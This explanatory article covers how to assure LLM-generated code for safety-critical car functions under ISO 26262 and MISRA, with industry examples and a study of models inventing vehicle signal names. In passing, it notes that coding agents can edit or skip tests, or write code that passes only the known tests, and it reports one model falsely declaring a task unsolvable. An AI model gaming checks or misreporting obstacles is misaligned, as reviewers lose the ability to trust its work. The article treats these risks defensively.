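# Checking AI-Generated Code for Safety-Critical Vehicle Functions

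## Vehicle software, safety standards and code-writing models

A modern road vehicle contains dozens of small embedded computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which read sensors and drive actuators such as brakes, steering motors, wipers and headlamps. For most of the history of ECUs, people either wrote the software by hand or drew diagrams that a program translated into code. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can now write this software, and carmakers have started using them to do so. "Generated code" means source code that such a model has written, whether in a single answer or over many steps of editing and testing. Some of this code will control when a car brakes, and anyone who produces or approves it needs to know what they must show before it may be used for that purpose.

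### What an ECU does every ten milliseconds

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the software in Scania's trucks. Each truck has tens of ECUs. Each ECU has several application modules and a scheduler with a fixed timetable, which calls each module's entry function every 10 milliseconds. The function typically reads its inputs from a real-time database on the ECU, does a computation, writes the results back and returns. Modules on the same ECU exchange data mainly through that database, while separate ECUs send each other signals over CAN, a standard vehicle network.

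The code is plain C, with no recursion, no unbounded loops and no parallel execution inside a module. It roughly follows MISRA C, a set of rules that restricts the language to constructs less likely to cause faults in critical systems, and Scania adds its own conventions.

One small function from the same work raises or lowers a timer value by one at each call and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. ECU code can measure time with counters like this. If the function is called every 10 milliseconds, 50 counts take half a second. A programmer who wants half a second but believes the period is 20 milliseconds will set the limit to 25 and get a quarter of a second instead. The C code looks right either way, because the scheduler sets the period and it doesn't appear in the function.

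### How a fault becomes a hazard

Suppose an emergency-braking function divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and brakes when the result, the time to collision, falls below one second. The obstacle is 30 metres away and the car is closing on it at 15 metres per second, which leaves two seconds. If the speed signal arrives in kilometres per hour, its value is 54. Code that treats this value as metres per second computes a time to collision of 0.56 seconds and brakes hard too early. If the signal is instead in metres per second and the code converts it as though it were in kilometres per hour, the closing speed comes out at 4.2 and the time to collision at more than seven seconds, so the car brakes far too late, if at all. A compiler will accept code with either unit error.

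A function can fail by acting too late. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in one 10-millisecond cycle, so losing a single cycle hardly matters, but over thirty lost cycles the car travels about four metres. A function can also act on time but do the wrong thing, such as requesting a tenth of the braking force needed.

Anyone collecting evidence about a safety-critical vehicle function should record different types of failure separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor inside an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They show that a log which counts failures without recording their type can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor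 tries to use it cautiously.

### From hazard to requirement to test

ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems. Engineers start by identifying the hazards, well before any code is written. For a hazard such as hard braking on a motorway with nothing ahead, they rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could still control the outcome. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. A higher level calls for more rigorous development and more independence in the checking.

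The engineers derive a goal from the hazard, here that the car must not brake hard without an obstacle, and then derive software requirements from that goal. One requirement might be to request full braking only if radar and camera have both reported the obstacle in five consecutive cycles. A programmer writes code to meet it. Testing starts with the single function, moves on to the modules working together, and ends with the software embedded in its ECU. Salako and Muhammad stress that the standard goes beyond general process guidance by requiring evidence at the level of individual software components. It also covers change control and the confidence that developers may place in their software tools. If those records are in order, a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the hazard behind it, or trace the hazard to its test.

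Verification means showing that the code meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements and the finished function are right for real use. The five-cycle rule, for example, guards against false braking but delays real braking by 50 milliseconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels nearly two metres. Code that always waits exactly five cycles passes verification, but only validation can show whether five is the right number. If a language model correctly implements a bad requirement, its code will pass verification and still be dangerous.

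Some dangers don't involve a malfunction. A camera-based system may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers such shortcomings. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI-based safety systems inside the vehicle, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians.

Unlike a neural network in the vehicle, a language model that generates code runs on a developer's computer or in a data centre. It produces ordinary C or C++, and no part of the model is installed in the car. The ISO 26262 software requirements therefore apply to the generated code as they do to code written by people, while the question about the model is how far to trust it as a development tool. A project can involve both cases, when a language model writes ordinary code that surrounds a neural network in the vehicle.

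### How a language model writes code, and how a loop repairs it

*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes how a system turns a written requirement into code. The system splits the text into tokens, fragments of a few characters each, then converts each token into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. Layers of "attention" combine information across tokens, so that a variable in the last line can depend on a unit named in the first. The system outputs the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the function is complete.

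That cycle does not compile or run the code. The model has only its training and the prompt, which has a limited size, so engineers have to supply conventions that a colleague would already know. *AI-enabled DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, 2025), a set of slides from September 2025, shows a prompt that asks for a driving controller. The prompt first describes the simulator's interface. The controlled car is number 0 in the list of vehicles, and in a lane change 1 means left and −1 means right. Without that description, the model could guess the sign wrong and write tidy code that sends the car into the wrong lane.

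Because a model's first answer is often wrong, developers usually place the model in a repair loop. When the code fails a check, the model receives the error and revises the code, and this repeats until the code passes or a limit is reached. Kirchner and Knoll built such a loop for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance to the car in front. Their program first checks that the main function has the expected name and location. It then compiles the code, runs the analysis tool cppcheck to find violations of style and design rules such as MISRA's, and runs unit tests. Any error goes back to the model. Code that passes all these checks moves on to a driving simulator for a second round of testing and refinement. Kirchner and Knoll advise against telling the model exactly which unit test failed and how, because it might then write code that works only for those tests.

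That advice points to the main weakness of such loops, which is that they end when the checks pass, though the checks never cover everything the code must do. A repair is plausible if the changed program passes the available checks, whether or not it is correct. A correct repair removes the cause of the fault and meets all the requirements, including those that no test covers. The oracle is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is right, such as a test's expected result, a simulator's pass rule or a person, and a loop can be no more reliable than its oracle. In the braking example, the faulty code would pass a test whose author had made the same mistake about units. Kirchner and Knoll use the term "safe state" for software that has passed both their static checks and their simulation. The term is generous, because such code has only met a list of predefined criteria, and its safety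 depends on what that list includes.

Kirchner and Knoll used language models from 2024. They wanted one that could run on local machines, to keep sensitive data in house, and among the small models they favoured Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion parameters. Current models are far stronger, and many now work as coding agents, which are language models with tools for searching a code base, editing several files, and running the compiler and tests. An agent can read the output and choose its next step. In Kirchner and Knoll's pipeline, a fixed script sets which checks run and in what order. An agent can choose much of this itself, and it can also edit the test files unless someone locks them.

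### Why older code generators are a different matter

The car industry has used automatic code generation for decades. An engineer draws a controller as a block diagram, often in Simulink, and a tool such as MathWorks' Embedded Coder or dSPACE's TargetLink translates the blocks into C by fixed rules. The diagram has an exact meaning, so a translation error can be defined as a case where the diagram and the code give different outputs for the same inputs. Given the same diagram and settings, a version of the tool produces the same code each time. The tool's maker can test each release against a large collection of diagrams and publish the known defects. A carmaker can use this evidence to qualify the tool, which means showing that the project may rely on its output for a stated use.

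A language model usually works from a prose description, which is rarely precise enough to check the code against. Randomness is a smaller problem, because developers can turn off the random choice of tokens and get nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. But rewording a sentence in the prompt may still produce a different program, and no set of rules lets anyone predict the difference. Success on a thousand prompts gives a success rate only for similar prompts, and the next one may be different. Engineers can also combine the two methods by having a language model draw the diagram and a qualified tool translate it. They can then rely on the translation, but they still have to check the diagram.

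Most of the trust in code written by a language model has to come from checks on each program rather than from the model's track record. At Scania, Amilon and colleagues treat generated code as untrusted, like code from subcontractors and junior developers, and check it against specifications that engineers do trust. They concede that a team of experienced engineers may not need every rule in these specifications in writing. Such engineers already know which functions a module may call and in what order, but when a model writes the module, somebody has to write that knowledge down.

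### Who uses generated code in late 2026

General Motors chief executive Mary Barra told investors on 28 April 2026 that AI generates nearly 90% of the autonomy team's code, according to the transcript *General Motors Co ($GM) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The team is developing an "eyes-off" version of Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driving system, for the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. "Eyes-off" means the driver no longer has to watch the road. Barra added that GM can simulate roughly a hundred years of human driving every day and had begun supervised tests on roads in California and Michigan.

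The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Barra's remark did not separate the software that will run in the car from the simulators, test scripts and data tools that a team like this also writes. The remark also did not cover who reviews the code. Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026) only expresses hope that qualified people check all of it. The figure of a hundred years a day describes the amount of testing, and the value of that testing depends on how closely the simulator matches real roads and on what counts as a pass.

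In October, Compton (2026) reported in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* that GM would bring the technology to more kinds of vehicle. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes how GM studies drivers by seating hundreds of volunteers in real cars inside a simulator and recording their eye movements and signs of stress. It also quotes an analyst who expects a group of companies to aim for similar launches around 2028. Barra is more careful about dates than she used to be. In a September interview with Fortune, *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026), she recalled having once predicted self-driving cars for 2019 and said that safety "gates everything we do".

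In *The best thing that you can do for your career*, Lichtenberg (2026) spoke to Joydip Saha, who manages the hands-free driving project at Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Chrysler. Saha said his team had built the system for a Jeep Grand Cherokee in six weeks with the help of AI tools, and that a similar project used to take a year or even eighteen months. He does not let engineers use AI to design the architecture, because "they will forget how to debug stuff", and he still test-drives every new build. The car was a development vehicle with a switch that cuts the system off, and the driver remains responsible because the system is supervised. Lichtenberg found that nearly everyone at the company who described a gain in speed also described checking the AI's output.

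Elsewhere the evidence is less direct. In a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer, Agentic AI for Automotive*, BMW Group asks for deep experience with coding assistants such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Its venture fund has also invested in CodeRabbit, whose software reviews code changes from people and agents (BMW Group, *BMW i Ventures invests in CodeRabbit to advance independent AI review*). Neither the advertisement nor the investment shows that generated code runs in a BMW. Among suppliers, the toolmaker TASKING contributed *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), a November article in Electronic Design on using agents to develop certifiable vehicle software.

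More than fifty companies and institutes have joined the European research project AI4SDV, which is building an open set of AI-assisted tools for developing vehicle software and assuring its safety. According to Fraunhofer IESE (2026), the German software engineering institute that contributes safety expertise, the project expects AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term and aims to cut errors in first complete versions of a function by more than 30%. Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at the institute, sees little point in writing software much faster if the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, arrives months late.

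None of this shows how much generated code already runs in cars on sale. The public figures measure output and speed, so a carmaker could meet all of them with code that brakes without cause. A supervising driver may still catch such a fault. GM's eyes-off system will remove that safeguard on stretches of motorway, so evidence that the code is safe has to exist before the car is sold. How much evidence a function needs depends first on the harm it can do, so a wiper controller needs less than an emergency brake.

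## Deciding how much evidence the code needs

Two grades determine how much evidence generated code needs. The ASIL reflects the harm the vehicle function could do. The tool confidence level reflects how much the project relies on the language model to be right. The ASIL comes first because it does not depend on who or what writes the code.

### Grading the function

Engineers start from hazardous events. A hazardous event combines a malfunction with a situation in which it could hurt somebody, such as braking for no reason with another car close behind. Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from a company that sells design tools for safety-critical software, reproduces the classes for the three ratings behind an ASIL:

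- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or death).
- Exposure to the situation runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

An event with a zero in any class needs no ASIL. For the rest, the engineers look up the result in a table of 36 combinations. The result depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough.

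A developer cannot lower the ASIL by arguing that the model usually gets this kind of function right, because exposure measures only the likelihood of the driving situation, not of the malfunction. Engineers also may not count safeguards inside the system they are grading, such as a second program that cancels braking when the radar detects nothing.

The ratings below are examples. In a real project, people who know the vehicle and its drivers have to assign the ratings and record their reasons.

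| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking with nothing ahead, on a motorway with a car close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Full braking with nothing ahead, in town at 30 km/h | S1 | E4 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Wipers start while the hood is open and a hand is near the linkage | S1 | E2 | C3 | 6 | QM |
| Wipers stop in heavy rain on a motorway | S3 | E3 | C2 | 8 | ASIL B |

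In the motorway case, both cars are doing 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, and the second car follows one second behind. The first car brakes at 9 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the first car is by then 49 km/h slower. The second driver then brakes just as hard, but the difference in speed remains and the cars collide before the first one stops. A collision at that difference can kill, which suggests S3. Motorway driving with a car behind is common enough for E4. The driver behind can do almost nothing in the time available, which gives C3. An engineer who expected the people in both cars to survive might choose S2, and the grade would fall from D to C. The braking requirement takes the highest grade among its events, so the milder case in town does not lower it.

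The wipers could start unexpectedly while an owner is topping up the washer fluid with the ignition on. ISO 26262 also covers incorrect use that the maker could reasonably foresee, so the analysis should include this event even if the owner was careless. The linkage could crush a finger (S1), and the owner gets no warning (C3). Few people have a hand there while the system has power, so the exposure is E2 and the grade is QM. If the engineers decided that workshop staff made the situation common enough for E3, the grade would rise to ASIL A.

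The QM rating applies to only one hazard of the wiper controller. Wipers that stop in heavy rain can leave a driver unable to see the road at speed, and the table lists that hazard as ASIL B. A developer who asks a model for "a wiper controller" is therefore asking for ASIL B code, unless the project separates the QM part from the ASIL B part and shows that a fault in the QM part cannot disturb the ASIL B part.

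The same code can also get different grades in different cars. If emergency braking fails to act while the driver is watching the road, the driver may still brake, so an engineer might choose class C2. In an eyes-off car, nobody is watching the road, so the class becomes C3 and the grade rises by one step.

Once the engineers know the ASIL, they can look up which methods the standard recommends. According to Ansys, the standard's tables mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. Some methods are alternatives, so the project picks one, while others are used together.

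### Grading the tool

ISO 26262 has a separate procedure for deciding how much trust a software tool needs. Engineers apply it to each stated use of the tool, so one language model can have several grades in the same project.

Engineers first determine the tool impact. The impact is TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction in the tool could neither introduce an error into the safety-related software nor let an existing one go unnoticed. Otherwise it is TI2. A model that writes code for the car is TI2, and so is a model that reviews code or writes tests, because it could miss an error.

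The next step is to rate tool error detection (TD), the confidence that the process will prevent or catch a malfunction of the tool. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2 and anything less TD3. The tool impact (TI) and TD classes together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3.

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, itemis' *Tool qualification*, a guide from a software company, lists the same four methods:

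1. confidence from use, based on a documented and relevant operating history
2. evaluation of the process by which the maker developed the tool
3. validation, which means testing the tool against the requirements of its use
4. development of the tool under a safety standard

For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A and B, the standard highly recommends either relying on confidence from use or evaluating the tool's development process. At ASIL C and D, it highly recommends either validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard. Ansys explains that one highly recommended method is enough.

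A project has to check everything that a TCL1 tool produces, though the classification is easy to mistake for a mark of quality. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* sums up TCL1 as "don't trust the tool". Validas, which sells tool qualification, points out that checking the output by hand can cost more than qualifying the tool. A carmaker that adopts a language model for speed could lose much of the time it saves to manual checking.

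### One model, checked fully or only skimmed

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for the emergency-braking function, and the project treats the answer like a new employee's first draft. To claim TD1, the engineers must list the errors the code could contain and name a check that would reveal each one. A test whose expected result comes from the requirement would reveal a wrong speed unit. A test with only four consecutive detections would show whether the code ignores the five-cycle rule. Review and a measure of structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would help expose a function that nobody asked for. Timing measurements on the ECU would reveal code that runs too slowly.

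If a suitable check covers every entry, the model is TI2 and TD1, hence TCL1, and does not need to be qualified. The engineers need to know which mistakes would matter in the code and how they would find them, but not why the model makes them. Validas works in a similar way with tools that prepare training data, turning each desirable property of the data, such as accuracy or completeness, into a list of possible errors.

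The project then has to trust its checking tools. If it relies on an analysis program to find violations of MISRA C, a violation that the program misses might go undetected through the rest of the process. In that case, the program is TCL3 and needs qualification. Validas reaches the same conclusion about verification tools in general.

Suppose a developer skims the function, sees tidy code with sensible names, and runs a few tests that the same model wrote. The model may have misread the requirement in the same way when writing the code and the tests. Detection is TD3 and the model is TCL3. Ansys gives the same grade to a code generator whose output nobody verifies. For an ASIL D function, the project would have to validate the language model itself or show that its maker developed it under a safety standard. Carefully checking most of the output gives TD2, which leads to TCL2, and a TCL2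 tool needs qualification too.

Coding agents complicate this because they can choose their own checks. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a paper on coding assistants for automotive software, describes a system with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. A developer can run the verification tool at any time, on any code, without going through the agent, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". When grading the tool, a check therefore counts towards TD1 only if the project can show that it ran on the final version of the code. The paper's own checks use custom rules inspired by automotive standards, so passing them would provide only part of the evidence that ISO 26262 requires.

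### Does generated code need special treatment?

Some engineers see no need for special rules for AI-generated code, and the text of ISO 26262 gives them good reason. Its software part requires evidence that each unit fulfils its requirements and contains no undesired functionality, whoever wrote it. MISRA (2025), the consortium behind MISRA C, explains in its introduction to automatic code generation that this part was written from the start with generated code in mind, as well as manual coding.

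Slotosch (2025), a co-founder of Validas, extends this view in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*. The paper proposes a chain of AI tools that design the architecture, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews, with only a few human interventions. The project classifies every AI tool under ISO 26262 and validates the results with traditional measures such as static analysis (examining code without running it) and code coverage. Slotosch describes the concept as mainly theoretical, without practical experience behind it.

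The braking function that mixed up kilometres per hour and metres per second is a good test for this proposal. Static analysis does not detect the error, because dividing a distance by a speed is valid code. If the AI tool that writes the test makes the same mistake, the code passes, and coverage still reaches 100% because it measures which lines the test executes, not whether the results are right. One of the few remaining human interventions must therefore be for somebody who knows what the speed signal contains to compare the expected results with the requirement. Slotosch's chain could work within the existing rules if it includes this step, but otherwise the claim to TD1 fails.

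There is a case for treating AI-generated code differently from code written by people. Bagnara points out in *The Qualification of Software Tools* that safety standards set requirements for the skills of everyone on a software team, including tool users. A language model has no professional record of such skills, and its failures are harder to predict. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) list unknown failure modes among the risks, along with sensitivity to wording, which they call "prompt brittleness".

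An author's competence matters because most checks only sample a program's behaviour. Suppose a project's checks find nine out of ten dangerous faults. If experienced engineers put such a fault into 2 of every 100 functions, one function in 500 still contains one after checking. If a model on an unfamiliar task does so in 20 of every 100, one function in 50 still contains one. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if the model made fewer mistakes than the engineers. In either case, the same checks leave different fault rates in the two sets of code. By contrast, a mathematical proof that covers every possible input holds regardless of how often the author makes mistakes.

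Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, take a position between the two camps. They find that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without suitable safeguards. An extended version sorts uses by impact, the model's autonomy and how observable its output is. They then compare the safeguards for each use with those that engineers already apply to traditional automation.

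The argument that ordinary verification is enough is stronger for code than for the hazard analysis or requirements behind it, because errors in code are easier to observe. A reviewer can read every line of a C function and test it. If a model drafts the list of hazards and leaves one out, nothing on the page shows the reviewer that it is missing.

Thomas and Wagner also consider how users may rely on the tools too much or reject them without good reason. Both affect the evidence. A reviewer who has approved fifty good functions may read the next one less carefully, and the review then no longer supports the project's claim to TD1. Otten and colleagues warn that engineers who use such tools constantly can also lose domain knowledge. An engineer who rejects a well-tested function and rewrites it by hand may add a new fault.

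Someone arguing against special rules for AI-generated code could still treat the engineer who submits the code as its author, so that the skill requirements apply to that engineer. This is reasonable if the engineer could have written the function and understands all of it, but not if they used the model because the task was beyond them.

So far the dispute has produced little data. Zafar (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, analyses what could go wrong between engineers and language models, recommends validation and training, and calls for empirical research on whether these work. On present evidence, generated code can follow the same rules as other code, but it needs a stricter argument that the checks are good enough, because the project cannot rely on a human programmer's experience. Scania's practice of writing down rules that experienced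 engineers already know fits that conclusion.

### What MISRA and the next ISO 26262 add

MISRA distinguishes between traditional code generators and language models. Its 2025 introduction covers generators that translate diagrams into code. The process for using them includes back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the diagram and the code on the same test cases and compare the results. With a language model that works from prose, somebody would have to build a diagram before engineers could run this test.

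The 2025 edition of MISRA C clarifies that projects should treat AI-generated code like handwritten code and should not apply the relaxed rule categories for automatically generated code, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard*. Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, explains that MISRA relaxes some advisory rules for generators such as Simulink, whose output is deterministic, and that language models' output is not guaranteed to be deterministic.

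The relaxed categories also assume that no person will read or change the code. For example, according to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, rules about confusing the letter l with the digit 1, or O with 0, do not apply to such code. People do have to read a language model's code, so the rules that protect human readers should stay.

The next edition of ISO 26262 will not soon settle how much evidence AI-generated code needs. In January 2024, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence. By July 2026, the expected date had slipped to the second quarter of 2028, according to *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) from the consultancy Omnex. Omnex expects the second draft at the end of 2026 and the draft for international comment at the end of 2027. The software part had drawn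 the most comments, about 300. Omnex lists five gaps for the committees to address, including the validation of machine learning inside the vehicle, but code written by a language model is not among them.

The parts of the new edition appear to be at different stages. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body, lists the software part as a working draft, while another DIN page already gives the safety management part a draft international standard number. The 2018 edition applies for now and may still apply to many cars after 2028, because the draft in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out. A team that starts an emergency-braking project today should plan on the 2018 rules.

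### Can anyone qualify a model that keeps changing?

Frequent changes to language models are a practical obstacle, but not a decisive one. Compilers, which turn source code into machine code, also change all the time. Slides from LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, describe its software as large, evolving and highly configurable, but note that many vendors have qualified their own compilers based on it. These vendors worked privately and at considerable cost, and often duplicated each other's work. A vendor can pick one release, test it, list its known faults and keep using it. A carmaker could do the same with a language model if it has the model's weights and runs them on its own computers. If a supplier hosts the model, the carmaker depends on the supplier to keep the old version available.

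The imprecision of prose requirements is harder to overcome. Testers can usually tell whether a compiler has translated a C program correctly because C has an international standard, but English has no comparable standard.

Each of the four qualification methods has this problem or a related one. A good operating history is little evidence of how the model will respond to a new prompt. Evaluating the development process would require the AI company to open its training to inspection, and even a well-run process does not show which functions the model will get wrong. Validation needs tests that represent the intended use, and no set of tests could completely represent "write vehicle software". Developing the tool under a safety standard would require tracing a model's billions of learned numbers back to requirements, and it is hard to see how anyone would do that.

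Qualification might be possible for a frozen model with one very narrow task, such as turning a fixed form of signal table into C declarations, because testers can define the output exactly. But a short conventional program could do the same job and would be much easier to qualify. For the open-ended tasks that make language models attractive, verifying the output is the only realistic route at present. LHP, an engineering consultancy, also treats the AI workflow as a tool under ISO 26262. For uses at the strict end of its scale, it advises leaving AI out until somebody has qualified it at TCL3, which would rule out language models for those uses, probably for years.

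Even a project that doesn't qualify the model should record which version wrote each function and from what prompt. LHP would reject an otherwise correct artefact that lacks this record. The record lets the project find every other function a model wrote if someone later discovers that the model tends to reverse a sign, but it can't show that the code is correct.

### The least evidence for each kind of task

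Otten and colleagues sort uses of a language model into four risk levels, based on autonomy and impact on the product. Their highest impact level covers any use that directly influences how the system behaves, so it would include code for both a wiper controller and an emergency brake. Whoever approves the code also needs its ASIL and an assessment of how well the model's training data and prompt cover the task. A task is in an unfamiliar domain if its interfaces, conventions or physical limits are rare or absent in both.

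The table below is this reference's own synthesis of the two, not a rule of ISO 26262. It groups ASIL A with B and C with D because the standard's preferred methods for qualifying a TCL3 tool change between B and C. In the table, a formal contract is a mathematical statement of what a function may assume and must guarantee. Independent verification is checking by a person, team or tool that did not produce the code and does not share its assumptions. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the code on the real control unit, connected to a simulated vehicle.

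| Function grade | Familiar task | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| QM | A full review by an engineer who could have written the code. A test for each requirement, with expected results that a person took from the requirement. | The evidence for a familiar QM task, a list of signals, units and limits that a specialist has confirmed, and a trial on the real device. |
| ASIL A or B | Every check that ISO 26262 calls for at that ASIL, with qualified checking tools where the project relies on them. Checks that the model can neither skip nor edit. A record of the model version and prompt. | The evidence for a familiar ASIL A or B task, a test for every item on the specialist's list, including missing and faulty signals, and hardware-in-the-loop tests of each interface. |
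| ASIL C or D | The evidence for a familiar ASIL A or B task at the higher ASIL's rigour, independent verification, and a proof of the safety requirements against a formal contract. If a proof is not feasible, back-to-back tests against a separately built model. | A formal contract that specialists wrote before the model began, a proof against it, independent verification, and all the evidence for an unfamiliar ASIL A or B task, with deliberately injected faults. Without the contract, a person or a qualified generator writes the code. |

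The hood example shows why even a function with a low grade needs a careful check. The function is QM and only a few lines long, but the model may lack information on whether a 1 from the hood switch means open or closed. If the code has this backwards, the wipers will run only when the hood is open. The task therefore belongs in the right-hand column, where a specialist confirms the signal and someone tries the function on the car. For an emergency brake at ASIL D, the formula for time to collision is familiar, but the signals of a particular radar may not be. The project should use the right-hand column until an engineer has given the model the radar's documentation and confirmed that the code follows it. The task can then be treated as familiar, though the function is still ASIL D.

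## Recognising a task the model does not know

Tasks in the right-hand column of that table take far more work than those in the left, so someone has to decide which column a task belongs in. It helps to check which names the code uses, where its numbers come from, and what happens when someone changes the prompt. The code's appearance is no guide, because code for an interface that never appeared in the model's training data can be as tidy and sensibly named as code for one that appeared thousands of times.

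### Stopping the wipers when the hood opens

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models for a Python program that turns off the front wipers when the hood is open. The program had to use the Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS), the industry group COVESA's standard catalogue of names for vehicle data and controls. Each name is a path through a tree. The program only needed to read `Vehicle.Body.Hood.IsOpen` and set `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`.

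Every model received three versions of the prompt. The shortest was one sentence that described the task and named the software library to use. A longer version added a list of 20 signals for the hood and the front wipers. The longest also included a code skeleton with the imports, the class and the start-up code, which left the model only two gaps to fill.

Seven of the models were small enough to run offline, including StarCoder with one billion parameters and three versions of CodeLlama with seven billion. None of them produced sensible code from any prompt. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex, ran online. Their failed programs went through a repair loop that used feedback from static analysis and runtime errors.

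Each program started with a score of 1.0. It lost 0.2 for a compilation or runtime error, such as a missing import, and 0.1 for using the wrong signal or mishandling one.

| Prompt | Model | First answer | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One sentence | GPT-4.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One sentence | Codex | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
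| With signal list | GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| With signal list | GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| With signal list | Codex | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| With list and skeleton | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | | |
| With list and skeleton | GPT-4.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | | | |
| With list and skeleton | Codex | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | | |

With the one-sentence prompt, all three online models used VSS signals that do not exist. They also guessed at what the library contained. Codex tried to import `subscribe_signal`, and when that failed it tried `subscribe_to_signal` from the same module. Successive repairs that each fail on a new, plausible name are one of the clearest signs of an unfamiliar task, because the error message shows only that the last guess was wrong.

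Given the signal list, the models stopped inventing signals but now confused two real ones. They set `Wiping.System.Mode` instead of the expected `Wiping.Mode`.

With the skeleton, GPT-4.1 first wrote a whole number to a signal that takes text, and one repair fixed it. GPT-4o first tried to set a read-only signal, then used `Wiping.System.Mode`, and succeeded at the second repair. Codex also began with `Wiping.System.Mode`. Both of its repairs left the wipers running with the hood open, and it then declared the task unsolvable with the signals provided, although both signals it needed were on the list.

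The list contained only signal names. According to Eclipse Leda's *Front*, a documentation page from an open-source vehicle software project, each catalogue entry also has a description, a data type and a label marking the signal as a sensor or an actuator. Those details would have shown GPT-4.1 that the value was text and GPT-4o that the signal was read-only.

The descriptions also make the study's marking debatable. According to Eclipse Leda, `Wiping.Mode` is the mode the driver requests, while `Wiping.System.Mode` controls the mechanism in detail and has a value, EMERGENCY_STOP, that stops the wipers immediately. An engineer worried about a hand near the linkage might well prefer EMERGENCY_STOP. Changing the driver's request could be the weaker choice if the next touch of the wiper stalk starts the wipers again. The right signal depends on how a particular car connects the two, which the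 catalogue does not specify.

Pavel and colleagues conclude that their results show "the need for caution when relying on generated code in unfamiliar domains". The advice is reasonable, but the study can't establish how much caution is needed. It covers one task in Python, while most ECU code is in C, and its models are now old. They do not state which Codex they used, and OpenAI has given that name to a model from 2021 and to a later coding agent. The score is a rough heuristic, since Codex's last two programs failed the only requirement and still earned 0.9. GPT-4o's score with the signal list started at 0.4, fell to 0.0 and finished at 0.4, and Codex's score with the skeleton never changed, although they report that scores improved consistently with all three prompts.

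The type of fault changed with the information in the prompt. Given one sentence, the models made up names, and given a list, they chose the wrong names from it. With a skeleton, most of the remaining mistakes were in how to use a signal. An engineer can therefore use the faults in a first draft as a hint about what the prompt lacks.

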